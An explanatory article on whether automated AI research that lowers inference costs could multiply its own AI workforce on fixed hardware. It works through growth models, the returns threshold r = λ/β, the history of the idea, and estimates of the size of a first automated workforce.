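# Can AI research that makes AI cheaper to run multiply its own workforce? The software feedback loop on fixed hardware

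## What is the feedback loop, and where did the idea come from?

The software feedback loop is a process by which AI systems that do AI research could enlarge their own workforce without any new computer chips. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI already have AI models write much of their code and carry out part of their research. If models come to do the whole of that research, from choosing a question to testing the answer, a company can run many instances of one model side by side as researchers. How many it can run depends on the computing power, or compute, that each instance needs, and lowering that need is one of the things AI researchers work on. The loop then has four steps:

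1. Automated researchers find a change to the software that lets the model do the same work with less compute.
2. Each running instance, or copy, now takes up a smaller part of the chips.
3. The same chips therefore hold more copies.
4. The larger workforce looks for the next saving.

"Software" here means everything about an AI system except the chips: the design of the neural network, the training method, the data, and the prompts and helper programs around the finished model.

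*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, contains a simple numerical example of the loop. One AI researcher uses all the available hardware and writes one paper a month. The ideas in its first two papers halve the compute a researcher needs, so after two months the same hardware can run two researchers, which together write two papers a month. Each copy needs less compute than the original researcher did but is no more capable. The second halving may take more papers because the easiest ideas are found first, and it comes sooner than the first only if it takes fewer than four. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill point out in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) that a feedback loop can exist without making progress accelerate.

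### Kinds of compute, kinds of efficiency

An AI company uses its chips for three kinds of work. Training compute produces a model, and training the largest models can occupy a big data centre for months. Inference compute runs the trained model, whether for customers or as an automated researcher. Experimental compute tests research ideas, mostly through training runs much smaller than the final one. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, treat these as separate inputs because a shortage of any one could hold up progress in its own way. They cite an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs and 90% into experiments. They found no public data on the share of research spending that goes to inference. This gap matters because an automated workforce runs on inference compute.

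Training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so a company that has just finished a training run can use the same chips for inference and start with a large workforce. Forethought estimated in March 2025 that the compute needed to train a leading model would run "probably hundreds of thousands" of copies, each producing about ten words a second. For research purposes, it makes more sense to convert this number into human-researcher equivalents, where a copy that needs an hour of computation to match a minute of expert thought counts as only a small fraction of a person.

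Efficiency also comes in two kinds. Training efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance. If the same test score takes half the compute, training efficiency has doubled. Inference efficiency is the useful work a model does per unit of inference compute, and it determines how many copies fixed hardware can run. OpenAI measured both for image recognition. The compute needed to train a system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, and the compute needed to run one fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017. In both cases, efficiency doubled roughly every 15 or 16 months.

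Training efficiency and inference efficiency can improve separately. For example, storing a finished model's numbers at lower precision makes it cheaper to run but doesn't reduce the cost of training it. Still, many training gains carry over to inference, because a better training method lets a smaller model perform as well as a larger one did before, and a smaller model costs less to run. Forethought expects the two to improve at roughly similar rates for language models overall. The distinction still matters when reading the evidence, because steps 2 and 3 of the loop depend on inference efficiency, while most published measurements are of training efficiency.

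Developers can also choose whether to use an efficiency gain to offer the old performance at lower cost, as OpenAI mostly did in moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-3.5 Turbo, or to use the saving for a more capable model, as with GPT-4. They tend to prefer the more capable model. To measure both on one scale, Forethought counts an improvement in capability as a "doubling" of software if it raises research output as much as doubling the number of copies would. This convention is convenient, but it assumes we can say how many ordinary researchers would produce as much as one better researcher.

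### Reading growth rates

Researchers report the speed of efficiency gains in at least three units, and the same rate can look very different in each. If a quantity multiplies by F in a year, it grows by ln F log points, where ln is the natural logarithm, and doubles every 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln F months.

| Log points a year | Factor a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 2 | 12 months |
| 0.92 | 2.5 | 9 months |
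| 1.10 | 3 | 7.6 months |
| 1.39 | 4 | 6 months |
| 2.30 | 10 | 3.6 months |

A rate of 0.92 log points is thus growth of about 150% a year, not 92%. Dividing the logarithm of a total over several years by the number of years gives the yearly rate. For example, Cunningham and colleagues note that the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. The natural logarithm of 700 is 6.55, which over seven years is 0.94 log points a year. Training efficiency therefore grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, doubling about every nine months.

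When factors multiply, their log points add, which makes log points useful for breaking down the growth of a workforce.

### Three ways for an automated workforce to grow

The number of copies doing research at a company comes from a short formula:

copies = chips × share of chips running researchers ÷ compute per copy

A company can run more AI copies on research by buying chips, moving chips from other uses, or reducing the compute each copy needs. Only the last of these is part of the software feedback loop.

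Buying chips also creates a feedback loop, since better AI earns revenue that pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues model this loop separately and expect it to be slower than the software loop. It is still strong at present, and they cite an estimate that the stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Moving chips to research can also cause a sudden jump in the AI workforce, as when a training run ends and hundreds of thousands of copies become possible. But the share of chips used for research cannot exceed 100%, so a company cannot keep increasing it for long.

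A hypothetical company expands its chips 3.3-fold in one year (1.19 log points), doubles the share of them that runs AI researchers (0.69) and cuts the compute each copy needs by a factor of 2.5 (0.92). Its automated workforce grows more than sixteenfold, or by 2.80 log points. The reduction in compute per copy accounts for a third of that growth in log points, and on its own would have multiplied the workforce by 2.5. Even this figure overstates the loop's effect if human researchers found some of the savings. A fast-growing population of AI agents inside a company is therefore weak evidence that the loop is at work, unless the company also discloses where the growth came from.

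Most models of the loop assume that hardware does not grow, partly because software can improve faster. Engineers can use many software improvements as soon as they have tested them, although a full training run still takes months. A better chip has to be designed and manufactured, and a new chip factory takes years to build. Davidson and colleagues divide the hardware side into a chip technology loop, in which AI designs better chips, and a chip production loop, in which AI and robots build more of them. Each cycle of the production loop needs physical labour. The software loop could start soonest, but they think it is the least likely of the three to sustain acceleration by itself. Leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation, they put the chances at very roughly 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production.

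The other reason is that a positive answer would matter for both forecasts and policy. Many people expect slow chip production to limit the pace of AI progress, and many proposals for governing AI rely on tracking chips or on rules that apply above a certain amount of training compute. If software alone can sustain acceleration, slow chip production won't prevent it, and the compute thresholds will quickly go out of date. Forethought assumes a fixed chip supply to isolate the effect of software. Nobody expects the supply to stop growing, and Forethought adds that more hardware would make rapid acceleration more likely.

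### History of the idea

The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, came close to describing the loop, including its cost saving, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). Good imagined engineers who, at great expense, build a machine with the latent intelligence of "the baby Newton", educate it, teach it how it works, and then ask it to design "a far more economical and larger machine". Good wrote that this would "unquestionably" lead to an explosive development in science, far faster than any before. He considered that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought it probably did not. One of the book's editors added in brackets that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make progress.

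The better-known version came three years later in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow, again "unquestionably". B. V. Bowden had said on television that building a machine with human intelligence was pointless when people could make human brains by having children. Good granted that a merely human-level machine would be uneconomical, but thought it fairly probable that twice the money would buy an ultraintelligent one.

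That reply assumes generous returns, with twice the spending buying a great deal more intelligence. The main argument leaves returns out. It concludes that the ability to design better machines would lead to an explosion, but doesn't specify how much better each machine would be or how much harder the next improvement would be to find. Cunningham and colleagues object on this point, because an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or some other input runs short. Even sceptics still usually start with Good's passage. Salvaggio (2026) opens *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* with it, then argues that skill at tasks with automatically checkable answers, such as coding, doesn't necessarily bring the other abilities that self-improvement requires.

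The tools for asking about returns came from the economics of growth, where AI was not the subject. Several models of the time implied that a larger research effort would make an economy grow faster. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, found this inconsistent with the record of the industrialised countries. In the United States the number of scientists and engineers in research and development had risen more than fivefold since the early 1950s, with no matching rise in growth. Jones proposed a modified model, which Cunningham and colleagues write for the AI case as

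dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology (for AI, the efficiency of the software), L is the number of researchers, and dA/dt is the pace at which they improve A. The exponent λ, at most one, is a parallelization penalty. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, so doubling their number less than doubles the pace. The exponent β measures how fast improvements get harder to find as the technology advances. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of L^λ × A^(−β). With β above zero, this rate falls as A rises unless L keeps growing. In Jones's model, the growth in L ultimately comes from population growth, which the model takes as given.

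Automated research removes that last assumption. If the researchers are AI copies running on fixed hardware, L rises whenever the software needs less compute to run. A now appears twice on the right-hand side, because it slows progress through β and speeds it up by adding researchers. The dispute about the loop is largely about which effect is stronger.

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson modelled an economy that could turn computers freely into human-equivalent labour, and concluded that it would double in size within months. In this early model of a machine workforce, the workers multiply because the economy builds more computers. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky observed that Hanson's model left out minds smarter than any human and their ability to invent still smarter ones. He had already popularised, and may have coined, the phrase "recursive self-improvement"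 for this process. Yudkowsky turned Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow into a question about the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much additional mental work an AI gets back when it puts mental work into improving AI.

Yudkowsky illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, which went critical in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron in it led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because a small fraction of the neutrons arrived late, from the decay of fission products. If the prompt neutrons alone had produced the same ratio, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky said he was not arguing by analogy, but the example distinguishes the size of a return from the delay before it arrives. He applied the word "prompt" to an AI that can reinvest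 its gains without waiting for new chip factories, and called a return below one an "intelligence fizzle". His explosive scenario is broader than the software loop because the AI in it may also buy or steal hardware. He offered no measured value for the return, but asked each side in the debate to write down its assumed returns in a form that historical evidence could contradict.

Economists took up formal modelling a few years later. Cunningham and colleagues trace their field to a 2017 paper by Philippe Aghion and co-authors, on the conditions under which automation could make economic growth explosive, and to Tom Davidson's 2023 "compute-centric framework", an early formal model of how AI progress might speed up as AI takes over more of the work. Such models let researchers quantify the case in which software progress keeps accelerating on fixed hardware, called a software singularity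 or a software intelligence explosion. They most want to know r, the returns to software research, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once.

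## When does the loop speed up, and when does it fizzle?

Each saving in compute enlarges the automated workforce, but the next saving usually takes more work to find. Forethought compares these two effects using two versions of its example, in which each copy writes one paper a month and the first two papers double efficiency. In the first version, each later doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before. In the second, it takes one and a half times as many.

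| Doubling | Copies at work | Papers needed (tripling) | Months | Papers needed (rising by half) | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.125 |
| 4th | 8 | 54 | 6.75 | 6.75 | 0.84 |

In the tripling case, the work grows faster than the workforce, so each doubling takes 1.5 times as long as the last and the loop fizzles. In the other case, the workforce grows faster than the work, so each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last. Times that shrink by a constant fraction add up to a finite total, here 2 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 8 months. Taken literally, this means the number of copies becomes infinite after eight months. Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold gain, take almost 19 years in the fizzle and seven and a half months in the explosion.

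The boundary between speeding up and fizzling is where each doubling of the workforce requires exactly twice as many papers as the one before (2, 4, 8 and so on). The workforce has also doubled by then, so every doubling takes two months.

We can convert these cases into r, the returns to software research, by counting all the papers ever written, not just those since the last doubling. If the field had one paper before the tripling case began, the running total goes 1, 3, 9, 27. Cumulative research triples each time efficiency doubles, so r = ln 2 ÷ ln 3 = 0.63. In the second case, if the field began with four papers, the running total goes 4, 6, 9, 13.5. It grows by a factor of 1.5 with each doubling, so r = ln 2 ÷ ln 1.5 = 1.71. A different number of earlier papers would change the first few ratios between successive totals, but later ratios would still approach 3 and 1.5.

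### The general condition

The general version replaces papers with a continuous flow of research effort. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write Jones's law as

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

Here E is the current research effort, which replaces the number of researchers, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. Doubling efficiency alone multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−β), so the growth rate halves when β = 1. Doubling effort alone multiplies it by 2^λ, which is 2 when λ = 1 but only about 1.41 when λ = 0.5.

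If AI copies do all the research on a fixed stock of inference compute c, then

E = c × A

and substituting this into the law gives

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × c^λ × A^(λ−β)

Everything in front of the last factor is constant. The growth rate therefore rises as A rises if λ is greater than β, falls if λ is smaller, and stays the same if they are equal. Written as a ratio, the condition for acceleration is

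r = λ/β > 1

Neither c nor θ appears in this condition. A company with ten times the chips gets through each doubling faster, but a larger fixed stock of chips does not change whether the loop speeds up or fizzles.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) connects the ratio λ/β to the earlier definition of r, the number of times efficiency doubles per doubling of cumulative research, by integrating the law over time. This shows that A^β grows with accumulated research, after a deduction for duplicated work. When λ = 1, no work is duplicated, so doubling cumulative research doubles A^β, and A itself doubles 1/β times. When λ is below one, the two definitions still agree if effort grows exponentially. If effort doesn't grow exponentially, they can give somewhat different values, but always on the same side of one.

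Erdil and colleagues give a third description of r that is useful for measurement. When research effort and efficiency both grow exponentially at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If efficiency doubles every year while effort doubles every two years, r is 2. This definition applies whether or not the researchers are people, so r can be estimated from the history of human research, before anyone has automated the work.

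### Which efficiency belongs in the equation

The step E = c × A depends on what A measures. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, separate two cases. If A is inference efficiency, the step is simple arithmetic. If A is training efficiency, the company's researchers become more capable but not more numerous, so Chan and colleagues have to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

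Tadepalli makes the assumption adjustable by letting research effort per unit of compute grow as A^η, so the threshold for acceleration becomes λη/β > 1. Setting η = 1 gives the ordinary condition, and a lower η makes acceleration harder.

η might be lower because some advances improve training efficiency more than inference efficiency. If researchers find a way for a model with half the parameters to perform as well as the original, running it takes half the compute. Training it takes about a quarter because, as Forethought notes, a smaller model also needs proportionally less training data when developers balance model size and data in the usual way. Training efficiency has then quadrupled while inference efficiency has only doubled, so η is one half. If all progress were of this kind, an r measured on training efficiency would have to exceed 2 before the loop accelerated. Improvements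 that help only inference raise η. An estimate of r only slightly above one is therefore weak evidence about whether the loop would accelerate, unless it comes with evidence about inference efficiency.

### How long each doubling takes

The same equation shows how quickly the loop speeds up or slows down. Each doubling starts with A twice as high as the previous one did, so the growth rate is 2^(λ−β) times what it was at the same stage of the previous doubling. The time needed changes by the inverse of that factor. Since β = λ/r, each doubling takes

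2^(λ(1/r − 1))

times as long as the last. The toy model fits this formula with λ = 1: an r of 0.63 gives a ratio of 1.5, and an r of 1.71 gives 0.75.

Forethought illustrates the range with r = 0.7 and r = 3, assuming the first doubling after full automation takes a month. The table adds the boundary case and gives times in days, with λ = 1.

| r | Ratio of successive doublings | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total for a 32-fold gain |
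|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 30 | 41 | 55 | 74 | 100 | 300 |
| 1 | 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 152 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 30 | 19 | 12 | 7.6 | 4.8 | 74 |

With r = 3 the equation reaches infinity after about 82 days, only eight days after the fifth doubling.

For a given r, the parallelization penalty λ changes how quickly the doubling times shrink or grow, but not whether the loop speeds up or fizzles. With λ = 0.5, successive doublings take 30, 24, 19, 15 and 12 days for r = 3, and 30, 35, 41, 47 and 55 days for r = 0.7. Both sequences are closer to steady exponential growth than they would be without the penalty. An explosion builds more slowly because a larger workforce adds less when its members duplicate each other's work. A fizzle slows more gently because, at a fixed r, a lower λ means a smaller β.

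Chan and colleagues apply the formula to average values from three fields of AI research (λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01) and find that each doubling would take 76% as long as the last. Their λ is higher than Jones's model allows, since it implies that researchers working at the same time help each other more than they duplicate each other's work. With the same r but λ = 1, each doubling would take 82% as long as the last. The loop would still speed up, but more gradually, so anyone forecasting dates needs to know both λ and β, not just their ratio.

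This model also limits how fast the doubling times can shrink. If improvements never got harder to find, β would be zero and r would be infinite. With λ = 1, each doubling would then take half as long as the last, and no faster pattern is possible unless improvements get easier to find. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes a model with this pattern that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In it, AI researchers double the speed of computers, and so their own speed, in two years, then one year, then six months, and the speed reaches infinity after four years. Solomonoff's model concerned hardware, and Ord points out that chip progress has needed a growing research effort.

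### A fizzle is not a stop

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* contrasts "fizzle" with "foom", terms it credits to Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress. In a fizzle, the software keeps improving. If the r = 0.7 case from the table continues, efficiency rises about 46-fold in the first year, 4-fold in the second and 2.4-fold in the third. The percentage growth falls sharply, but the company adds more copies each year than the year before.

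That holds for any r between 0.5 and 1, if λ = 1. At 0.5 growth is linear, with the same number of new copies every month. Below 0.5 the monthly additions shrink, but in the equation they never reach zero.

A fizzle can also start very fast. Forethought considers an r of 0.9 with a first doubling that takes only three days. Efficiency and capability together would double about 30 times in the first year, which Forethought equates to five years of progress at the pace of early 2025. The second year would bring about one and a half years' worth of progress, and the third about one year's worth. Someone living through the first year might reasonably call it an explosion. The threshold concerns only whether growth speeds up or slows down after full automation, not how fast it starts.

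The threshold also applies only to fixed hardware. If the compute running the researchers grew at a steady exponential rate, efficiency in a loop with r below one would eventually grow exponentially too, at r/(1 − r) times the rate of compute. At r = 0.7, efficiency would double two and a third times for every doubling of compute, so even a loop that fizzles on fixed hardware can greatly amplify the effect of new chips.

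### At the threshold

When r is exactly 1, the extra researchers offset the extra difficulty and growth is exponential. Epoch AI sets this case aside because a quantity that could take any value is unlikely to be exactly 1, but Forethought suggests that human reactions could hold r there. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many countries tightened restrictions when infections rose and relaxed them when infections fell, which kept the number of people each patient infected close to 1 for long periods. Similarly, governments or companies might slow AI research when progress seemed too fast and remove obstacles when it seemed too slow.

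Values of r near one matter more in practice. With λ = 1, each doubling is about 3% shorter than the last if r = 1.05, and about 4% longer if r = 0.95. Even after a thousandfold gain in efficiency, the next doubling would take 72% as long as the first if r = 1.05, and 144% as long if r = 0.95. Ordinary variation in the pace of research could hide such a trend for several doublings, so an observer might not be able to tell which side of the threshold the loop was on.

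### Infinity in the equation and in the world

For any r above one, the equation gives infinite efficiency at a finite date. The model can be used without believing this will happen, and Ord doubts that anyone working in the field expects it to. The toy model becomes unrealistic by the twentieth doubling in the accelerating case, when about 524,000 copies would have to produce roughly 4,400 papers in six hours. More than a hundred copies would have to share the work of each paper, which would take a single copy a month. The model assumes that any piece of research can be divided among any number of workers, but some steps have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Chan and colleagues add that hardware speed is limited.

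Ord turns this into a precise condition using the loop's generation time, the time it takes to go round once. Suppose finding an improvement, building it into the next version and putting that version to work always takes at least a week. Then only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so efficiency stays finite however strong the returns are. Efficiency can become infinite in a finite period only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into that period.

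A minimum generation time doesn't rule out acceleration. If each round brings a larger proportional gain than the last, growth can still outpace any exponential, with doubling times shrinking towards zero, while every round takes a week. In the usual equation, all growth that is faster than exponential reaches infinity in a finite time, so it is easy to miss that growth can be faster than exponential without doing so. Ord thinks an explosion would take this form by default, because real feedback loops proceed in steps.

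The equation can still be useful well before it breaks down. Exponential growth describes the early spread of many things that later level off, and accelerating growth could similarly describe software progress for a while. That period would be short because progress would be so fast, but efficiency could rise by a very large factor during it. The key quantity is the number of doublings before r falls below one, as it eventually must when software approaches physical limits.

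### One test, several notations

Researchers write the same threshold in several ways. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) use φ for the exponent that describes how existing technology affects the discovery of more. Since φ = 1 − β, the condition λ/β > 1 becomes φ + λ > 1. They also multiply λ by 1 − γ, because fixed experimental compute supplies part of the research effort in their model, and when γ = 0 the condition is again φ + λ > 1.

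Cunningham and colleagues calculate the elasticity of the pace of discovery, dA/dt, with respect to A, which is the percentage by which dA/dt rises when A rises by 1%. They add up every route by which A affects discovery. The simple model has two routes. Existing software affects discovery directly, which contributes 1 − β, and it enlarges the workforce, which contributes λ. The loop accelerates if the total exceeds one. Dividing λ, the effect of research effort, by one minus the direct effect gives λ/β again, which they call the return to R&D.

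Ord's notation is the easiest to misread because r stands for the whole exponent 1 + λ − β. An r of 0.5 means growth with the square of time in Ord's notation, but linear growth in the notation used here if λ = 1. The table translates the two cases worked through above.

| Where | Quantity | Accelerates when | Fizzle (λ = 1, β = 1.43) | Explosion (λ = 1, β = 0.33) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, Epoch AI, Chan and colleagues | r = λ/β | above 1 | 0.7 | 3 |
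| Whitfill and Wu, with γ = 0 | φ + λ | above 1 | 0.57 | 1.67 |
| Ord | r = 1 + λ − β | above 1 | 0.57 | 1.67 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | total elasticity of discovery | above 1 | 0.57 | 1.67 |

All four tests have a threshold of one, and any given case falls on the same side of it in every test. Away from the threshold, the tests' values cannot be compared directly.

### What the derivation assumes

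The derivation assumes full automation, because doubling the copies doubles research effort only if the copies can do all of the work. While people still have to do some of it, extra copies may have to wait for them. Tadepalli adds a second condition, that AI must take over the remaining tasks fast enough, and finds that the slower of the two processes determines the overall pace.

The model also treats copies as interchangeable, so that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. If some research needs stronger researchers and can't be done by adding weaker ones, a growing workforce achieves less than the equation implies. But Ord regards the model as closer to a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and would presumably do so when that was more useful than making them cheaper to run.

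The third assumption is that research consists entirely of thinking. E is the number of researchers and excludes the compute they use to test their ideas. Epoch AI warns that the model overstates the case for an explosion if experiments matter a lot and software progress doesn't greatly reduce the compute they need. The number of copies could then double while the number of experiments they can run stays about the same.

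The sequences above hold r constant, and Forethought offers several reasons for doing so. If researchers find easy ideas first, and each idea improves software by some percentage, steady growth in efficiency requires exponentially growing research. A field with many independent problems, whose difficulty varies over orders of magnitude, should behave roughly this way. For decades, the costs of transistors and solar panels have similarly fallen by a regular percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, but this evidence is indirect because it concerns production more than research. Chan and colleagues also note that economists have tested these models on growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates considered here.

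Cunningham and colleagues show how r could change partway through. Suppose the total compute needed to run a model is the sum of what two processes use, and AI researchers are good at improving only one of them. At first, savings on that process cut the total substantially, and progress may accelerate. As its compute use approaches zero, the other process accounts for nearly all of the total, and further savings hardly matter. They call this a growth spurt. A value of r above one would be correct during the spurt but would badly overpredict later progress. Forethought accepts that an error in its assumption of a constant r could overturn its analysis, though it considers the assumption more plausible than the main alternatives.

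## What if the first automated researchers are too expensive to run in large numbers?

The condition r > 1 applies when AI copies do all the research. A real company would start with human researchers, and if each automated researcher takes a lot of compute, the copies might at first add only a few percent to the workforce. Doubling the number of copies would then barely enlarge the total workforce, so progress could slow for a while even with r above 1.

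In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu write the number of copies as

copies = A × K / c

Here K is the company's inference compute, and c is the compute it takes to run one AI that can replace one human researcher, measured when such an AI first exists. A is the efficiency of the software, which we can set to 1 at that moment. The company therefore starts with K/c copies. With a human research staff of H, total research labour is

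L = H + A × K / c

This version puts all inference compute to work on research, and using only a tenth of it leaves a tenth as many copies.

The variable c is the compute needed to run a whole researcher-equivalent. If an instance needs 100 seconds of thinking to do what an expert does in one, c is 100 times the compute needed to run that instance. Estimates of the first automated workforce differ mostly in this multiple.

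### How large the first workforce could be

Forethought expected that within a few years of 2025, the compute used to train a leading model would be enough to run many millions of copies. If each copy matched a top researcher, the model's developer would have the equivalent of millions of top researchers. But reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, do better with more compute. Forethought therefore also considers the possibility that the first AI to match experts across all of AI research might need to think for thousands of seconds to equal one second of expert thought. In that case, ten million AI systems would do the work of only a few thousand people.

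We can roughly estimate the multiple from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, which compares people and models by tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. A person thinking at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, or 30,000 an hour. On software tasks that take a person an hour, OpenAI's GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens. The multiple was therefore between about 3 and 33, far below the thousands in Forethought's pessimistic case. However, GPT-5 could already do these tasks, and the multiple may be much higher for research that a model can only just do.

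Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. Dividing that output by human thinking speed gives 80 million workers, while dividing it by the tokens GPT-5 used on software tasks gives 2.4 to 24 million. Epoch AI's combined estimate was 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. A different method, which divides OpenAI's computing power by that of a human brain, gives about 100,000. The 7 million figure applies only to work that AI could already do, so it is not an estimate of how many complete researchers OpenAI could have run.

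OpenAI's hardware has grown since that estimate, which assumed that the company ran its models on the equivalent of 480,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip used as a standard unit. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's total at about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with about half used for inference for its products. That half is 1.8 times the earlier figure, enough for about 13 million workers if the tokens per task and the compute per token stay the same.

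But those chips serve customers, and a company may not want to move many of them to research. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario of rapid AI progress, expected a leading company to spend 4% of its compute on running automated researchers in 2026 and 6% in 2027. Dean thought a higher share would give the company plenty of researchers but too little compute for their experiments. Dean forecast that the 6% share would be enough to run 300,000 copies in early 2027, each thinking at about 20 times human speed.

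The number of copies also depends on how fast they run. In one of Dean's calculations, 1,000 specialised chips can run 440,000 copies of a very large model at 45 tokens a second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each. The second arrangement makes each copy 30 times faster but produces only about a fifteenth as many tokens in total. A company might accept this loss for work in which each step can't start until the previous one finishes, but it would then have fewer researcher-equivalents by any count based on tokens.

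*Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs* gives a much smaller starting workforce. The essay, written when OpenAI was spending about $5 billion a year on compute, assumes that three years later a company has compute worth $15 million an hour, that a top human expert costs $300 an hour, and that an AI of the same ability costs ten times as much. The company could then run 5,000 of these AIs at once. Because they work around the clock, they work about four times as many hours as people, so they are equivalent to 20,000 experts.

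This calculation uses all of the company's compute. With Dean's 6% of compute, the same assumptions give only 1,200 expert equivalents. But the essay's author expects the shortage to last perhaps three months or less, partly because very heavy use of inference is probably wasteful, which leaves room for quick savings. If the cost fell 50-fold in a year, 20,000 expert equivalents would become a million.

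For comparison, *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* describes a later stage, in which running one top researcher at human speed takes only a fifth of an H100. A company with 10 million H100s could then run 10 million researchers on a fifth of them. The requirement per researcher is an assumption in a thought experiment, but it illustrates how far c might fall from its starting value.

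### One cost for easy and hard research

The formula uses a single c for all research, but the cost of matching a human researcher seems to rise with the difficulty of the work. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. It estimated that people need very roughly $2,500 of labour to cut the training time by a further 1%. METR then gave AI agents more than $10,000 in long runs. The break-even budget, at which people would have achieved just as much, ranged from zero to about $3,000.

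An agent gets further than a person would for the same money until it reaches its break-even budget. Beyond that, it falls behind, and running it a second time may not help. METR's explanation is that agents can find only some kinds of improvement, so a second run has fewer left to find. If so, c may be extremely high for the harder improvements, and a large budget would buy fewer researcher-equivalents than K/c implies.

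The models in the test are no longer the strongest. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR measured them again, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made significant improvements. The dollar figures are also a poor measure of inference cost, because experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks a better set-up would make the agents cheaper but probably wouldn't raise the largest speed-up they reach.

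Spending inside AI companies shows how much inference researchers find worth using. By mid-August 2026, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation used more than $600 of inference a day at list prices, and the 90th percentile used more than $7,000, according to *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported use of up to $23,000 a day in November. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, measured recent growth in the list-price value of this use. We can't work out c from these totals, because they would rise if researchers ran more agents at the same cost each, making the workforce larger, or if each task took more compute, making the workforce more expensive.

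### The share of research that AI has to do

Whitfill and Wu work out what happens in the long run. To find whether progress is speeding up at a given moment, we need a further calculation that isn't in their work. It starts from Jones's law, in which the growth rate is proportional to A^(−β) × L^λ.

Let s be the share of research labour that AI copies supply. Human staff and hardware stay fixed, and a unit of AI labour can replace a unit of human labour in any task (in practice there may be tasks that AI can't do at all). Now suppose efficiency rises by 1%:

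1. Further improvements become harder to find, which lowers the growth rate by β percent.
2. The number of copies rises by 1%, so total research labour rises by only s percent of its size, where s is a fraction such as 0.5.
3. The additional labour raises the growth rate by λ × s percent.

Growth speeds up if the gain in step 3 exceeds the loss in step 1, that is, if λ × s > β. Dividing by λ gives

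s > β/λ = 1/r

AI must therefore do more than 83% of the research if r = 1.2, more than half if r = 2 and more than a third if r = 3. If r is below one, the required share exceeds 100%, so growth slows however much of the research AI does.

Growth accelerates once AI supplies more than H/(r − 1) researcher-equivalents. If a company starts with N of them, growth accelerates immediately only if r is above 1 + H/N. The table applies this to a company with 1,000 human researchers.

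| Starting workforce | AI equivalents | AI share | Accelerates at once if r is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very costly AI | 100 | 9% | 11 |
| AI at ten times human cost, on 6% of compute | 1,200 | 55% | 1.83 |
| Forethought: ten million systems, 3,000 seconds per expert second | 3,300 | 77% | 1.30 |
| AI at ten times human cost, on all compute | 20,000 | 95% | 1.05 |
| Epoch AI: brain-based count | 100,000 | 99% | 1.01 |

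Above about 20,000 equivalents, human staff hardly affect the result, and the test is close to the simple r > 1. Starting with a few thousand or fewer makes a real difference, because a plausible r could then be too low for acceleration at first but high enough in the long run.

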